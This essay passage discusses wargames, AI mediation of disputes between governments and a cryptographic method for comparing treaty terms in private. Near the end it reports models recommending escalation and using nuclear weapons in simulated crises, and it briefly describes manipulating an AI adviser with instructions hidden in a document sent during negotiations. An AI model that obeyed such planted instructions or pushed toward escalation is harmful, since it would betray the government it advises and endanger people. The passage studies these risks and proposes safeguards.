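Games are also a weak guide to what leaders would do in a crisis. If players launch a military attack in 3 of 10 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, even if the runs were independent and the players were a random sample of future leaders. In practice, facilitators learn from earlier runs, players know that nobody will die, and volunteers tend to be interested in AI already. Smith and colleagues make the more modest claim that games help researchers work out which factors matter in a poorly understood problem.

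All the players in the RAND exercise represented the American side. A joint exercise could show whether the two governments' plans are compatible. If American officials planned to send their first notice to China's foreign ministry, but Chinese technical staff expected it at a cybersecurity agency, both sides would discover the mismatch in an afternoon. They could exchange a list of such mismatches without revealing how either would respond militarily.

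### What AI advisers could add

Exercises can show that two governments need an agreement, but not what it should contain. In 2018 Dafoe suggested that AI might help by mediating disputes and finding mutual gains between strangers. A simple example is a trade across issues. Suppose government A values getting its way on chip exports at 8 and on incident reports at 2, while government B has the opposite priorities. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 5. If each gives way on the issue it cares about less, each gets 8. Skilled negotiators already find such trades, but an AI adviser could search across hundreds of issues at once.

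Dafoe also imagined a voter who promises to support a small party if 40% of other voters do the same. States could make similar promises. Suppose three states would each join a treaty if two others did, and a fourth would join if three others did. None would join first, but an AI adviser given all four conditions would find that the states can all join together.

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. People in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for each small group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the highest predicted support overall. The model then revised the statement in response to members' criticism. Across studies with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements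 to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points.

These effects are modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Participants also gave nothing up by agreeing with a statement about the voting age, unlike a state that signs an agreement.

In 2025 Andrew Konya and colleagues reported on a harder case, their work with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peace campaigners between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Language models helped turn what participants had written into joint statements, and the researchers kept those that had support on both sides. The final statements included demands to world leaders, and at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with each one. So the method can work across a bitter conflict, at least among people who already want peace. There was no comparison group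 without AI, so it is unclear how much the models contributed.

AI can also negotiate directly. In a competition that researchers at MIT described in 2025, people from many countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations with one another. Friendly negotiators reached more deals, but dominant ones got a larger share when they did reach a deal. Research on people has found the same trade-off, and a government choosing an AI adviser faces it too.

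Differences between models also matter. In Project Deal, which Anthropic described in 2026, the company's models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and made 186 deals. Employees with a stronger model got better prices, but those with a weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. A small country that used a cheaper, weaker model to negotiate with the United States might also fail to notice that it was at a disadvantage.

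In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents in a scientific dispute together design a test that should settle it. Rival governments could try something similar with disagreements about AI risk. This would be easier than negotiating a treaty, because they would only have to agree on what evidence would count.

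### Comparing terms in private

Negotiators usually hide the least they would accept, so they may miss a deal that suits both sides. Dafoe mentions cryptographic methods that let investigators search encrypted data for signs of a crime without reading it. Two states could use related methods to compare their terms without revealing them.

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating over when to warn each other of AI incidents. They draw up six packages together and give each a code number. Each government then decides privately which packages it could accept.

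| Package | Code | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any break-in, within 24 hours | 2 | Yes | No |
| Any break-in, within 72 hours | 3 | Yes | No |
| Break-ins at hospitals, power grids or military networks, within 24 hours | 4 | Yes | No |
| The same, within 72 hours | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Physical harm only, within 24 hours | 6 | No | Yes |
| Physical harm only, within 72 hours | 7 | No | Yes |

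The comparison works like putting two locks on each code, and the order of the locks makes no difference:

1. Each state picks a secret number. A picks 3 and B picks 5.
2. A raises each code it accepts to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Code 5 becomes 125, which leaves 10. A sends B all its results in random order: 8, 18, 10, 4.
3. B does the same with the power of 5, so its code 5 becomes 3,125, which leaves 20. It sends A the numbers 17, 20, 2.
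4. Each state applies its own secret number to the other's list and returns the results in the order they came. B turns A's list into 16, 3, 19, 12. A turns B's list into 14, 19, 8.
5. Only 19 is on both lists. Each state sees which of its own entries became 19, and it is code 5 for both.

The two states have found that they could both accept a 72-hour deadline for break-ins at hospitals, power grids and military networks. With such small numbers, either state could discover the other's secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use enormous numbers and scramble the codes first.

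The procedure reveals slightly more than the overlap. A entered codes 2, 3 and 4 and none matched, so it knows that B rejects them. Because B sent three entries and only two packages are left, A can also work out B's whole list. The states can prevent this by adding dummy entries until both lists are the same length.

None of this requires AI, though an AI adviser would be useful beforehand to suggest packages that neither government had thought of. A related cryptographic method has also worked in practice. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers used it to trade contracts for growing sugar beet, and they found the market price without showing their bids to the only company that bought their beets.

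### False entries, biased advice and reluctant leaders

A state can cheat by leaving out terms it would accept. Suppose one package is worth 4 to A, and B is sure to accept it. Another is worth 10 to A, and B accepts it with probability *p*. If both packages match, the states draw lots. A's expected gain is 4 + 3*p* if it lists both packages and 10*p* if it lists only the better one, so leaving one out is better for A when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If both states leave out acceptable terms, they may find no match even when there is a package both would accept.

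A state could also enter all six packages to learn which ones B accepts. The states can make this risky by having the system reveal only one randomly chosen match and by treating every entry as a real offer. A state that entered a package it disliked might then be committed to it, though no procedure can guarantee that the state would keep its word.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, without an outside subsidy, no voluntary procedure can find every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit and can't be sure that a deal is possible. Better AI doesn't change that result, because it comes from the two sides' incentives, not from a lack of intelligence. But a procedure is still useful if it finds more deals than ordinary negotiations, which suffer from the same bluffing.

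Some evidence supports the objection about biased advisers. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington tested seven language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. All of them treated countries differently, often suggesting milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. These simulations have the weaknesses of any game, but they are a good reason not to let a model make the decision.

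An opponent could also manipulate an AI adviser, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it sends during the talks. Some contestants in the MIT competition tried similar tricks.

Each state can reduce the danger by using its own adviser. Participants at a 2019 meeting on cooperation over AI proposed work on AI "fiduciary agents" (summarised by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence*). In law, a fiduciary must act in the client's interest. Testers can also swap the countries' names in a scenario to see whether the advice changes. If two governments share a mediator, both would need to run this test themselves, on the same version of the model. They could still miss a hidden bias that appears only in rare cases.

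Leaders may refuse to delegate to AI at all. Opponents could easily attack a president for accepting a treaty found by a computer, and a general would not want to enter his country's real limits into any machine. Some people expect this reluctance to fade as AI takes over more work in governments and armies. They also hope that rivals will let AI systems enforce agreements between them. AI enforcement would make promises much easier to believe, but if it went wrong, both countries might be unable to get out of it.

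Governments don't have to delegate that much to benefit. The private comparison can end with a message that an overlap exists, and diplomats can then take over. If there is no overlap, neither leader has made a public offer that the other has turned down. The first trial could cover a minor matter, such as which details belong in a notice of an AI incident. A bad entry would do little harm there, and officials could compare the result with what they would have agreed anyway.
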